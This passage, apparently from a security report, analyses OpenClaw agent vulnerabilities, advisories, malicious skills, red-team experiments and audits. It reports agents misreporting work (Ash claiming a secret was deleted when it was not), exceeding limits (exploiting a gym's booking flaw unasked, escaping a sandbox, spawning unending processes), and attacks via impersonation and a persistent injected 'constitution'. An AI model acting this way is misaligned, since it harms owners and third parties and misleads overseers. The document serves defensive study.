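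The scans also miss many people at risk. CyberDesserts searched OpenClaw's own ports, so it would have missed a gateway behind a reverse proxy on an ordinary web port, the setup O'Reilly warned about. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes a search for internet-facing machines affected by the control-page link flaw. But that flaw also worked against gateways that accepted only local connections, which no internet scan can detect.

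A reachable gateway may still require a password. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the installations it found vulnerable. The flyingpenguin post reports this as 63% running with no authentication, a much more specific and alarming claim.

About half of the machines in the March count were on servers rented from three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The scans therefore describe people who run agents in data centres better than people who run them on a laptop at home. CyberDesserts cites GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, which saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's main port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software can use that port too, but the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) also recorded requests for OpenClaw by name on a decoy server that spring.

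### How quickly owners update

There is little direct evidence on how quickly owners install fixes. The closest evidence is a SecurityScorecard snapshot from 9 February, which flyingpenguin quotes. In it, 15,200 of 42,900 exposed installations (35%) were vulnerable to known flaws that let an attacker run commands.

Claw Times names the flaws behind such figures, and Gamblin's tracker shows that version 2026.1.29, released around 30 January, fixed at least one of them. If SecurityScorecard judged machines by their version, about a third of the visible ones lacked a fix that had been available for ten days.

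Some of the other two-thirds may not have needed to update, because OpenClaw was growing very quickly in those ten days and anyone who first installed it in February got the fixed version. Among people who already had it in January, the share who updated could be much lower than 65%. A second snapshot of the same machines would help to settle this by showing how many had changed version.

About one in five of the entries that Shifat and colleagues collected had no patched version to install at the time. But Costa found that fixes were listed in 250 of the 261 advisories for the seven Python AI packages with the most advisories. Those projects were under heavy scrutiny and had active maintainers, so they may not be typical.

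### Malicious skills

In early February, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Later reports raised the total to 1,184, according to Li and colleagues. flyingpenguin quotes an estimate for March of about 900 from Bitdefender, an antivirus company. According to CyberDesserts, Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, found that 36% of skills had a prompt injection risk.

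These studies measure different things. Koi Security's 12% is a share of the marketplace at one time. The 1,184 is a running total from a period when ClawHub was growing, so it can't be converted to a percentage of the original 2,857. Snyk's 36% refers to skills with a weakness, which a skill can have even if its author means no harm.

The number of malicious skills also overstates how many people made them. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills and traced 335 of them to one campaign, which mostly spread software that steals data from Macs. Publishing a skill at the time required only a GitHub account at least a week old, so one group could upload hundreds. None of the counts shows how many users installed a malicious skill, and O'Reilly had already shown that anyone could fake ClawHub's download figures.

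### Why advisories contain so few skill and prompt injection flaws

By mid-April, hundreds of malicious skills had appeared on ClawHub, but only 28 of the 470 advisories concerned plugins and skills. Advisories cover few malicious skills because an advisory describes a fault in a piece of software, lists the affected versions and, ideally, names the version that fixes it. A malicious skill works as its author intended and has no fixed version. An owner's unsafe setting, such as one that exposes a gateway to the internet, usually doesn't belong in an advisory either.

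Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill called "yahoofinance" whose instructions told users they had to install a helper program first. The program was malware. The skill didn't need to defeat any of OpenClaw's checks, because the runtime treated its text as trusted and the user ran the download. Someone reported it to the project as an ordinary GitHub issue, whereas the advisories about skills that the researchers describe concern flaws in OpenClaw's own code, such as a path traversal during plugin installation. The 6.0% therefore measures how often people found flaws in that code, which is almost unrelated to how often a skill is dangerous.

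The share of advisories attributed to prompt injection depends heavily on how researchers sort them. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each advisory to a single part of OpenClaw, and 2.3% fell under the model's context. flyingpenguin also used one category per flaw and got a similar result, three out of 119. But an attacker may use prompt injection to reach a flaw in another part of OpenClaw. Prompt injection was the main way to exploit the canvas flaw that Girnus reported, for example, but sorting by location would put that flaw under the canvas tool or the gateway.

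Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels for each advisory. They read 100 advisories closely and found that prompt injection played a part in 18. In ten of those, the software also gave the model too much power to act. The researchers had to infer this from the descriptions because GitHub's form has a field for the type of coding error but none for whether a language model was involved. Their sample covered different software, so OpenClaw's true figure isn't necessarily 18%, but it is probably well above 2.3%.

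Severity scores don't reliably make up for the missing label. Gamblin's tracker lists a flaw in which text from a Slack channel's description could enter the agent's instructions. The flaw's title refers to remote code execution, but its score is only 3.7, which is rated "low". Another flaw, in which a folder's name could enter the instructions in much the same way, has a score of 8.6. A team working from the highest score down would reach the Slack flaw near the end.

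People who search for flaws also have reasons to favour ordinary coding errors. A scanner can trace a file path through the code and show that nothing checks it, but it can't show from the code alone that a model will obey a hidden instruction. People who report flaws for credit need findings that maintainers will accept, and some projects, such as Hermes Agent, don't treat a filter bypass as a vulnerability. Rejected reports normally stay out of the public record, so nobody can count how many prompt injection findings were rejected.

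*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and identified 521 weaknesses. Access control weaknesses were the most common, at 35.3%, which is consistent with the advisories. Injection made up 16.7%, and unsafe execution, which includes malicious skills and plugins, made up 11.7%.

That 16.7% isn't directly comparable with the 2.3%, because Akhond and colleagues' injection category includes ordinary failures to check input. Those were more typical of the GitHub issues, while the Reddit posts were more often about prompt injection. The posts also partly repeat the news. One cites a count of more than 900 exposed gateways, which its author had presumably read somewhere. The posts are better evidence of what worried users than of what happened to them.

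Skills account for a small share of advisories, but that clearly doesn't mean they are low risk, since independent searches found hundreds of malicious skills. The evidence is less clear for prompt injection. Advisories understate how often attackers can use it to reach other flaws, but neither the advisories nor the scans count successful attacks, and models resist some attempts, as Kennedy found with OpenClaw's file-editing tool.

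OpenClaw had already announced its VirusTotal scans of skills when the snapshot of 190 advisories was taken later in February. Only seven of those advisories were about plugins and skills, so a project that set its priorities by advisory totals would have concentrated on the gateway and the messaging channels and left skills until much later.

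## Experiments, source-code audits and commissioned reviews

Advisories record only the flaws that somebody looked for and the maintainers accepted. Researchers who run an experiment or an audit can choose their own question, such as whether a stranger can persuade an agent to hand over its owner's email, or how many known flaws a code-checking tool would miss. They can therefore find problems that the advisories leave out, and test whether old advisories help to find new flaws.

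### Twenty researchers against six agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from the experiment and five more in which the attack failed.

Each agent had an email account and ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server. Its owner, other researchers and sometimes other agents could write to it on Discord, a chat service. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six could run any shell command and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their standing instructions.

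Most of the successful attacks were ordinary conversations. An agent named Jarvis refused to give a researcher the social security number in one of its owner's emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number and bank details included. The owner's details were invented. After someone who was not its owner claimed to be short of time, another agent, Ash, gave them a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine.

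Ash also wiped its own mail set-up to protect a secret a researcher had emailed it. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email company's website. False reports like this are particularly dangerous with agents, because an owner may make later decisions assuming the job is done.

In another attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed the trick in a channel where it had already spoken with the researcher, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrator access. Trusting names that users can change also caused many of the messaging-channel advisories. Those flaws were in OpenClaw's code, whereas here the model made the mistake. Fixing the code that admits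 senders would not have stopped this attack, because the researcher already had permission to write to the agent.

One prompt injection kept working after the conversation that started it. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document stayed on a website where the researcher could edit it, and so change Ash's instructions, at any time without speaking to Ash again. The researcher later added invented holidays with rules for each. Ash followed the rules, and on one holiday tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

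The agent refused all the cruder injections, which used encoded text, instructions inside an image and fake administrator commands. The researchers tried more than 14 variations on one of these approaches. The attacks that worked looked like normal requests, so a filter that searches for suspicious phrases would probably have missed them.

Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches, but their experiment cannot show how often such failures happen. They set out to prove that failures were possible, chose representative cases and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. For example, several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. One of the eleven cases is mainly about two agents helping each other to download a research paper, so it would be wrong to conclude that 11 of 16 attacks worked. Claude and Kimi cannot be compared fairly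 either, because the agents faced different attacks.

Readers can check many of the details because the team published its Discord logs. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions* collects proposed corrections from people who compared the paper with those logs.

### Steinberger's objection

Steinberger considers the paper a prime example of researchers gaining attention from alarming results. He objected on OpenClaw's site that the team had disabled the guardrails, used no sandbox, and given the agents broad shell access and full administrator rights (sudo). He wrote that the team then presented the results "as if this is what users get out of the box". He also pointed out that OpenClaw's trust model assumes one trusted person per agent, not a group of strangers.

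He is mostly right about the settings. The paper's first version reports unrestricted shell access and no limits on tools, though it mentions sudo only "in some cases". His point about sandboxing needs some qualification, because the virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers. But they did not protect the email accounts and memory files inside them, which the attacks damaged.

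The first version lists these choices among the team's changes to OpenClaw's standard set-up. But it does not mention that they went against OpenClaw's security advice, and the abstract refers to "realistic deployment settings". In a later version on the project's website, Shapira and colleagues added that the shell access differed from the defaults and that they had not followed OpenClaw's recommendations. They now describe the tested system as "homebrewed", with many users. Steinberger's criticism of the original was therefore fair, and the correction addresses most of it.

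His complaint makes the standard installation sound safer than it is. OpenClaw's own documentation describes loose default rules for commands on the host machine, though it may cover a later version than the researchers used. A code audit from June 2026 found that the sandbox was off by default, and Steinberger tells groups and companies to turn it on. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, warned of OpenClaw's "limited built-in security controls" and told users to add their own guardrails. An ordinary owner may therefore have had almost as little protection against a bad command as the researchers did.

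The presence of strangers matters more. Keeping everyone but the owner off Discord would have prevented the impersonation and the leak of Jarvis's email. It would not have stopped one researcher from overloading an email server with more than ten messages, each with an attachment of about 10 MB, because anyone who knows an agent's address can do that. Some failures can happen without an attacker. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, as an owner easily could, it started two background programs that would never stop and announced that the set-up was complete.

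*Agents of Chaos* is therefore good evidence about shared agents but weaker evidence about a private assistant with one user. Shared agents are still a realistic case. Steinberger writes that companies now run OpenClaw in production and that most of the project's hardening work has addressed threats from multiple users.

### One set of attacks on six products

Unlike an open-ended experiment, a fixed set of tests can measure how often attacks succeed. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories and ran them on OpenClaw and five products based on it. Each category covers one part of an attack, such as stealing passwords, gaining extra rights or copying data out. The success rate is the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

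The results depended on both the model and the software around it. In the category for preparing an attack, which includes bringing in outside tools, OpenClaw had a success rate of 0% with GPT-5.4-Mini and 14% with Kimi K2.5. KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's own version of OpenClaw, reached 57% with the same Kimi model. The difference was larger for attacks that spread to other machines, at 8% for OpenClaw and 67% for KimiClaw.

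KimiClaw adds a web interface with a remote terminal and file transfer, and passes requests to an OpenClaw gateway. It also blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, but that filter clearly did not make up for the added capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the added software because the model was the same. They are probably right, though KimiClaw can also run in the cloud, and a different environment might explain some of the difference.

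Other products had different weak points. In Tencent's QClaw, attempts to steal credentials succeeded 86% of the time, and attempts to copy data out succeeded 80% of the time. In Zhipu AI's AutoClaw, attempts to gain extra rights succeeded 70% of the time. Owners of these products can't rely on a security assessment of OpenClaw itself.

The percentages are imprecise because the categories are small. The 205 cases are split into 13 categories, an average of about 16 each, so one case changes an average category's percentage by about six points. Some categories seem to be smaller, since 8.33% is one success in twelve and 14.29% is one in seven. The gap between 8% and 67% is too large for one or two cases to explain, but a single case may account for the gap between 0% and 14%.

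The most common weakness was reconnaissance, in which an agent lists accounts, probes a network or looks for valuable files. These attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. But an administrator might need the same information for legitimate work, so an agent that always refused would be less useful. The better defence is to stop the agent from moving on to more harmful steps without permission.

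Few of these results would qualify as advisories. Under OpenClaw's trust model, it is not a flaw when an agent obeys a dangerous request from someone entitled to give it orders, and there may be no faulty code to fix. The tests are more useful for choosing a model or deciding which actions should need the owner's approval.

### Turning old advisories into detection rules

Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in OpenClaw's code. Their system, ClawAudit, uses the project's published advisories to write rules that detect similar flaws elsewhere in the program.

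They began with 602 advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026. For each one, they looked for the commit that fixed the flaw and took the code as it stood just before it. They could not find the fix for 130 advisories, and another 26 involved no code that their tools could read, which left 446.

They then split the advisories by date, using the 229 published before 1 April to write the rules and setting aside the 217 published later. After finishing the rules, they tested them once on the later group. This kept them from adjusting the rules to fit that group.

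ClawAudit's rules work with two existing tools that inspect code without running it. Semgrep compares code with templates of risky patterns. CodeQL turns a program into a database that rules can query, for instance to check whether a function that opens a file also calls another function that checks the file's location. Many of the rules similarly look for a dangerous operation and then for the check that should accompany it.

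Two measures describe how well such a tool works. Recall is the share of real flaws that it detects:

recall = real flaws detected / all real flaws.

Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct:

precision = correct warnings / all warnings.

A tool that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall and be useless, because almost all of its warnings would be wrong.

On the 217 later advisories, the new rules greatly improved recall:

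| Tool | Standard rules only | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 detected (21.7%) | 145 detected (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 detected (13.8%) | 163 detected (75.1%) |

Semgrep had about 2,815 standard rules, but they mostly describe mistakes in ordinary web applications, and they did badly. Of the 446 advisories, 15 concerned symbolic links, files that point to another location and can lead a program outside its permitted folder. Semgrep detected none of these with its standard rules and 13 with ClawAudit's rules.

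Rules based on the reports up to March did about as well on advisories published in April and May as on the ones Zhang and colleagues had studied. With Semgrep, recall was 65.5% on the earlier group and 66.8% on the later one. With CodeQL, it fell only from 79.0% to 75.1%. This is direct evidence that a project can reuse community reports as a defence, because the same kinds of mistake recur and a report can help to find flaws that its author never saw.

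The recall figures are probably somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if a tool gave any warning anywhere in a file that the maintainers later changed to fix it. A warning about a harmless line would count, and a fix that touched several files gave a tool more chances to match by accident. Running the same rules on the repaired files would help identify accidental matches, because a rule that had found the real flaw should usually stop giving the warning after the fix.

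The test also covers only reported flaws. Someone who reads an advisory about a missing path check may look for more missing checks, so later reports may resemble earlier ones more than undiscovered flaws do.

Low precision is the main obstacle to using the rules. Zhang and colleagues ran them on OpenClaw's code from 5 June 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each tool and found three correct in each sample, a precision of 12%. At five minutes per warning, a maintainer would need about seven working weeks to check all of Semgrep's warnings.

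Even 12% may be too high. The sample covered many different rules, and it contained no correct warnings from the broad rules that produce the most warnings. A warning also counted as correct if the code matched the risky pattern, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. With only six correct warnings in 50, the true figure is very uncertain.

But all six came from narrow rules, including the one that flagged the sandbox being off by default. Steinberger says OpenClaw already runs Semgrep and CodeQL on proposed changes. Adding only the narrow rules and applying them only to changed code would avoid most of the false alarms and still catch some repeated mistakes before release, though nobody has yet measured how many.

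ClawAudit's rules are much less effective when flawed code looks normal. Some of OpenClaw's protections are lists of forbidden items, and a list with a missing entry looks just like a complete one. Even with the rules, Semgrep detected 38% of these flaws and CodeQL 50%. Code rules can detect an unsafe default but cannot determine whether a model will be deceived, so neither tool could have predicted that Jarvis would refuse to reveal a number and then forward the email that contained it. MITRE had suggested in February that the most dangerous attacks on such systems might abuse trust, configuration and autonomy as well as low-level bugs.

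ClawAudit also could not learn from the 130 advisories without a traceable fix, which made up more than a fifth of the total. An advisory that links to its fix is more useful to future defenders than one that only names the fixed version.

### A review by Trail of Bits

OpenClaw also had a professional review through Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched in June 2026. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in its first week. The engineers use OpenAI's models to search for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, they check the results themselves before the maintainers receive them, and help write patches and tests.

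AISLE had likewise used AI to search OpenClaw, but it was an outsider and chose its own targets. A Patch the Planet review starts with a conversation with the maintainers. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one maintainer values this chance to explain which parts of the code had received less attention. Outside reporters rarely have that information and tend to search where others are already searching.

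Another maintainer writes that the programme found nine new flaws in four days, despite a professional audit the year before and "countless" AI searches. These comments are anonymous and Trail of Bits chose them for its own website, so they are weak evidence of typical results. But they suggest that repeated scanning can still miss many flaws.

The review of OpenClaw found 24 confirmed flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own account, lists two as high severity, 16 as medium, six as low and none as critical. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter a long-term support release.

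About 8% of these flaws were of high or critical severity, compared with 33% of the 446 advisories in ClawAudit's benchmark. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier reports may have already led to fixes for many of the worst flaws, especially if serious flaws are easier to notice. But the reviewers may also have examined different parts of the program or scored severity differently. OpenAI is also not a neutral sponsor, because it has ties to OpenClaw.

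### Faults that earlier reports had shown

The summary describes four faults that recurred in the review. In one, permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent handled a request in several steps. Suppose a colleague is allowed to ask an agent questions but not to change its settings. The agent passes the colleague's request to a second process, which records only the agent as the sender and so applies the agent's wider rights. The colleague can then change the settings without permission, even though each step looks legitimate.

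Public reports had already shown a similar mistake. A project representative explained one case in an April discussion on Hacker News, *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*. OpenClaw checked whether a person could approve new devices, but not whether a device would get more rights than that person had. Someone who could approve devices but lacked administrator rights could therefore approve a device that asked for them. The representative considered the practical risk very low for an owner who used the agent alone.

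The reviewers also found differences between what OpenClaw checked and what it then did. The two file flaws that Cyera reported in OpenShell are examples, and a later advisory in the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux system, describes another. Before version 2026.6.5, the gateway and a connected device could have different settings, so an action that someone approved under one's settings could do more than they intended under the other's.

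Another recurring fault came from having several internal names for the same thing. If one part of a program blocks a user under one name and another part uses a different name for that user, the block may have no effect. In a related mistake, the command filter did not recognise shortened option names.

The fourth fault has no such clear precedent. OpenClaw sometimes checked a person's permission when a long task began and never checked again. If the owner later withdrew that permission, the task could keep its old access. One check is usually enough for an ordinary web request, which finishes in moments, but an agent may work for hours and has to check again before each sensitive action.

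Months of public reports had pointed to most of the general problems before the review began. Steinberger's own list of bugs repaired in the spring includes confused privileges, approval mistakes and connections that gained wider rights when they resumed. Failures to enforce permissions were also the largest group in ClawAudit's benchmark, with 77 advisories. Yet the reviewers found new examples, probably because most of the earlier repairs had fixed individual flaws and left the scattered checks in place. The maintainers had a good idea of where to look from the reports, but they still needed somebody to search the code for the remaining cases.

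### Repairs after a review

OpenClaw fixed its reported issues faster than most projects in the programme. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues across 72 codebases, and the projects had accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%. Another 207 patches were waiting for approval. The remaining 1,376 issues had no patch, although writing patches is part of the programme's purpose. Anderson's point that defenders can find more flaws than they can fix applies to well-funded reviews too.

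AI can also write patches, but their quality is disputed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. Both models rarely produced a complete fix. They often blocked only some of the attack routes, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching" and published data from its own work.

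Six difficult flaws are too few to show how AI patches perform in general, and Trail of Bits has an interest in defending its own programme. The study also recommends supervision by skilled engineers, which Patch the Planet provides. Still, the incomplete repairs the study describes closely resemble those people made to OpenClaw's command filter. A maintainer who receives an AI-written patch should therefore check whether it fixes every place where the mistake occurs.

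Thorough repairs matter more as sandboxes become less dependable. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine used to contain agents. It escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. Steinberger's advice that owners turn on sandboxing is still sound, since sandboxing blocks many simpler attacks and accidents. But a project can't rely on a sandbox to contain the damage from an unrepaired permission flaw.

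## Maintainers' accounts of sorting reports and setting priorities

Projects normally keep rejected security reports private, so only the maintainers know how many there are. Steinberger gave OpenClaw's figures for 10 January to 30 April 2026 in a post on OpenClaw's site defending the project's security record. In those 111 days, the project received 1,309 reports. Its maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. The remaining 28 were presumably still open.

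A report therefore had about a 41% chance of becoming an advisory. Reports with the label "critical" did much worse:

| Label | Reports | Published | Invalid | Still open | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 0 | 12.8% |
| Any other | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 28 | 43.4% |
| All | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 28 | 40.9% |

Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. His figures may exaggerate the pattern, because they seem to use each report's current label. A report filed as critical leaves that group if maintainers accept it but lower its rating to "high", whereas they have little reason to relabel a report they are about to close. If they had lowered the rating of just 50 valid reports, about a tenth of the 521, reports filed as critical would have been valid about as often as the rest.

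Outsiders can check the number of published advisories. In *State of the Claw*, a conference talk from that spring, Steinberger gave an earlier count of 1,142 reports, with roughly 469 published. Suwansathit and colleagues independently counted 470 advisories up to 15 April. If the talk's figures also date from mid-April, another 167 reports arrived in the second half of the month, or about 11 a day. That is fewer than the 16.6 a day Steinberger gave in the talk, which fits his later statement that the number had fallen.

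Nobody outside the project can check the 746 rejections. The maintainers decide which reports about their own code are valid, and every advisory they publish is bad publicity. They did publish 535, so they clearly weren't rejecting every embarrassing report. But the 746 probably include some repeat reports of real flaws, since Steinberger's totals don't count duplicates separately.

Companies that sell security tools have the opposite incentive. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, objects that vendors' large totals are mostly self-reported and hard to compare. For example, the software company Chainguard recorded 18,016 "vulnerability instances" among its customers, but these came from only 886 different CVEs.

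### The time it takes to read reports

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, says a popular open-source project used to receive two or three reports a week. OpenClaw received about 83 a week. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Robinson suggests that one report may take a maintainer two to eight hours. In 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, a maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick says it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report before starting on a repair.

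The table applies these estimates to OpenClaw's 746 invalid reports, assuming a 40-hour week.

| Time per report | Total time | Full-time people needed for the 111 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 373 hours | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 746 hours | 1.2 |
| 2 hours | 1,492 hours | 2.4 |
| 8 hours | 5,968 hours | 9.4 |

The lower estimates are probably closer for most of these reports. One of Steinberger's examples is "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE", which treats an intended function of the agent as a vulnerability. A maintainer can close a report like that in minutes. But someone still has to read each report to tell whether it is that kind, and Steinberger said in his talk that automated systems could not yet be trusted to settle every case. Even the lowest estimate amounts to more than half of one person's job, and most of the project's maintainers have jobs elsewhere.

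The critical label makes it harder to choose which reports to read first. Maintainers closed nearly seven critical reports as invalid for every one they published. At two hours per report, they spent about 14 hours on false alarms for each real critical flaw. They still can't sensibly leave critical reports until last, because a real one may need a fix the same day.

OpenClaw also contributed to the flood of bug reports at other projects. According to Axios, it let almost anyone set up an agent to search open-source projects for bugs and submit the results without supervision. Many of the people behind these reports can't answer a maintainer's questions about them. In one case, after Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's work, the agent allegedly published a blog post disparaging him. It apologised the next day.

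The organisations that process advisories have a backlog too. According to OpenUK, GitHub reviewed and published 1,560 advisories in May 2026, more than a third of the 4,101 that GitHub reports for all of 2025. The backlog began long before AI reports became common. In *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, a study of advisories and bug bounty reports, Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) count 197,609 advisories that GitHub had not reviewed by September 2023, at least 63,852 of which described publicly documented flaws.

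### Which reports describe a flaw

Steinberger writes that OpenClaw needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". Its maintainers can cite a rule from the written trust model when they close a report. They mainly consider whether somebody got past a control that OpenClaw supports, such as a password check, an approval, an allowlist or a sandbox. The table gives examples from OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, its later trust model and the flaws it has fixed.

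| Part of OpenClaw | A flaw | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A stranger gets in with the wrong password | Someone who already has the owner's token uses it |
| Shell commands | A command gets past the owner's allowlist | A filter misses a disguised command, but no control fails as a result |
| Files | A sandboxed program reads a file outside the sandbox | The owner tells the agent to save a file anywhere on the machine |
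| Plugins | A plugin writes outside its folder during installation | An installed plugin runs code with all of OpenClaw's rights |

Some behaviour that the maintainers consider expected would surprise an ordinary owner. According to OpenClaw's trust model, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can by default read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including conversations with other people. The maintainers close reports about this because they treat everyone who shares a gateway as trusting one another. An owner can limit this access by narrowing the default setting or running separate gateways.

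Other harm falls outside the rules. TechSpot reports that an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book him into a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and, without being asked, used it to jump the queue. The gym might call that an attack, but nobody bypassed OpenClaw's own controls, so under the trust model there is probably nothing to report.

A strict reading of the policy could also exclude useful reports. The policy lists "Public Internet Exposure" as out of scope and tells owners not to put the gateway behind a public reverse proxy. O'Reilly's January report concerned gateways set up that way and led to one of the project's first important security fixes. A maintainer applying this list could have closed the report, even though the code was wrong to trust local connections as it did. The same policy names O'Reilly as responsible for security and trust at OpenClaw,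 so he presumably accepts the rule.

The early policy listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. As of September 2026, the trust model excluded them unless they also bypassed a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. That wording allows reports like Girnus's on the canvas tool, where prompt injection was a way to exploit a missing path check.

### A hard case

An agent can change some of OpenClaw's settings through a tool that only the owner's sessions can use. The developers kept a list of forbidden settings to stop a deceived model from changing sensitive ones, but they later added new settings without listing all the sensitive ones. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a model manipulated by prompt injection could therefore change how OpenClaw ran commands or where it sent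 credentials, and the changes could survive a restart.

The maintainers accepted this report and rated it high because the model is not the owner, and the list existed specifically to keep the model from making the owner's decisions. They could reasonably have closed the report, since the attack starts with a prompt injection, only the owner's agent has the tool, and the policy treats anyone who can change the settings as a trusted operator. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with a short list of settings the model may change and blocks all others, so a new setting is protected even if a developer forgets about it.

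The decision was reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the trust model. By default, the same model can run shell commands on the owner's machine without approval, so a manipulated model could probably edit the settings file that way. OpenClaw's maintainers would call that expected behaviour. Whether a dangerous action counts as a flaw can therefore depend on whether the developers had already tried to prevent it. Because reports of missing defences may not count as valid, a project that sets its priorities by valid reports will tend to repair its existing defences and neglect to add new ones.

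A written trust model is much better than deciding each case from scratch. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) recommend in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that every project publish one that includes the set-ups the project advises against, so that maintainers have "something to point to" when they decline a report. They accept that it won't stop every bad report.

OpenClaw's policy also asks for eight items in each report, including the affected component, steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of its effects and advice on repairing it. Reports without the last three go to the back of the queue. A later version, in OpenClaw's instructions to reporters, also requires an explanation of why the finding is in scope. A language model can fill in most of this form convincingly, and a hobbyist who has found a real problem may struggle with it. The demonstration is the useful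 part because it is hard to fake. Steinberger seems to agree, writing that he would rather have a slightly broken report with a real reproduction than "perfectly formatted slop".

### Severity scores and actual exposure

Steinberger mainly objects that severity scores ignore how people use the software. In his talk he discussed a flaw, rated at the maximum score, that let a device with limited permissions gain wider ones. He argued that almost nobody used limited devices, because most people have either full access to a gateway or none. Another alarming flaw, he said, affected only owners who exposed their gateway token in ways that the recommended private set-up avoids.

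If he meant the control-page link flaw, the second argument is wrong, because that attack also worked against gateways that accepted only local connections. An owner who had followed the advice was still at risk until the update.

His first argument is better, although even a rare configuration has users. Suppose a program has 100,000 installations. One flaw scores 10 but affects only 1,000 of them, and another scores 6.5 but affects them all. Maintainers who can fix only one might reasonably choose the second. But anyone who runs one of those 1,000 installations should treat the first as an emergency. The score can't set the right priority for both maintainers and these owners, so an advisory also needs to state clearly which settings put an owner at risk.

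Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that outsiders tend to exaggerate how severe flaws are, and that only the person who bears a risk can judge it, because nobody else knows how that person has set up the software. They are criticizing people who report flaws, but the argument applies equally to maintainers, who can't see how a particular company has configured OpenClaw and may just as easily underestimate a flaw.

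What counts as rare can also change quickly. In August 2026, a few months after Steinberger dismissed limited permissions as barely used, OpenClaw 2.0 included them in its biggest new feature, shared sessions. An administrator can let a colleague only watch an agent, make suggestions, write drafts or take part fully. The trust model describes OpenClaw's roles for teammates as "collaboration guardrails", not as a way to isolate people who distrust one another, but companies may rely on them more heavily than that description warrants.

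### Where the work went

Steinberger reports that most of the hardening dealt with threats from multiple users, which most owners never face. Some of it made OpenClaw worse for those owners. The maintainers tightened allowlists, accepting that this would break features on single-owner machines where the old arrangement had been fine. Seven of the maintainers told GitHub in an interview that users complained about tighter limits on where an agent could work, and that looser limits risked security incidents.

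This is an odd priority for a project that doesn't support mutually distrustful users on one gateway. Steinberger points to the companies that now depend on OpenClaw, but the trust model may also explain it. A report that a user got around a permission check is valid because the user has clearly crossed a boundary, whereas a lone owner's biggest worry may be a prompt injection that crosses none. Most of the later advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied concerned the gateway and the messaging channels, where OpenClaw decides who may do what. Reports probably led the maintainers to prioritise these problems, although companies were asking for the same work.

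Reports had less influence on the effort to shrink OpenClaw's core. The maintainers moved features into plugins, which leaves less code in every installation and fewer outside packages for an attacker to tamper with. Koc told GitHub that recent attacks on such packages had pushed the team to cut its dependencies and get to know the people who maintain the rest. One of those attacks reached OpenClaw indirectly, through a package that its Teams or Slack integration used. Steinberger also wanted plugins so that people could experiment without adding every idea to an already sprawling program.

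Moving a feature into a plugin protects only the owners who don't install it. Plugins run inside the gateway with all of OpenClaw's rights, and the policy treats them as trusted code, so an owner who needs six of them may be no safer than before.

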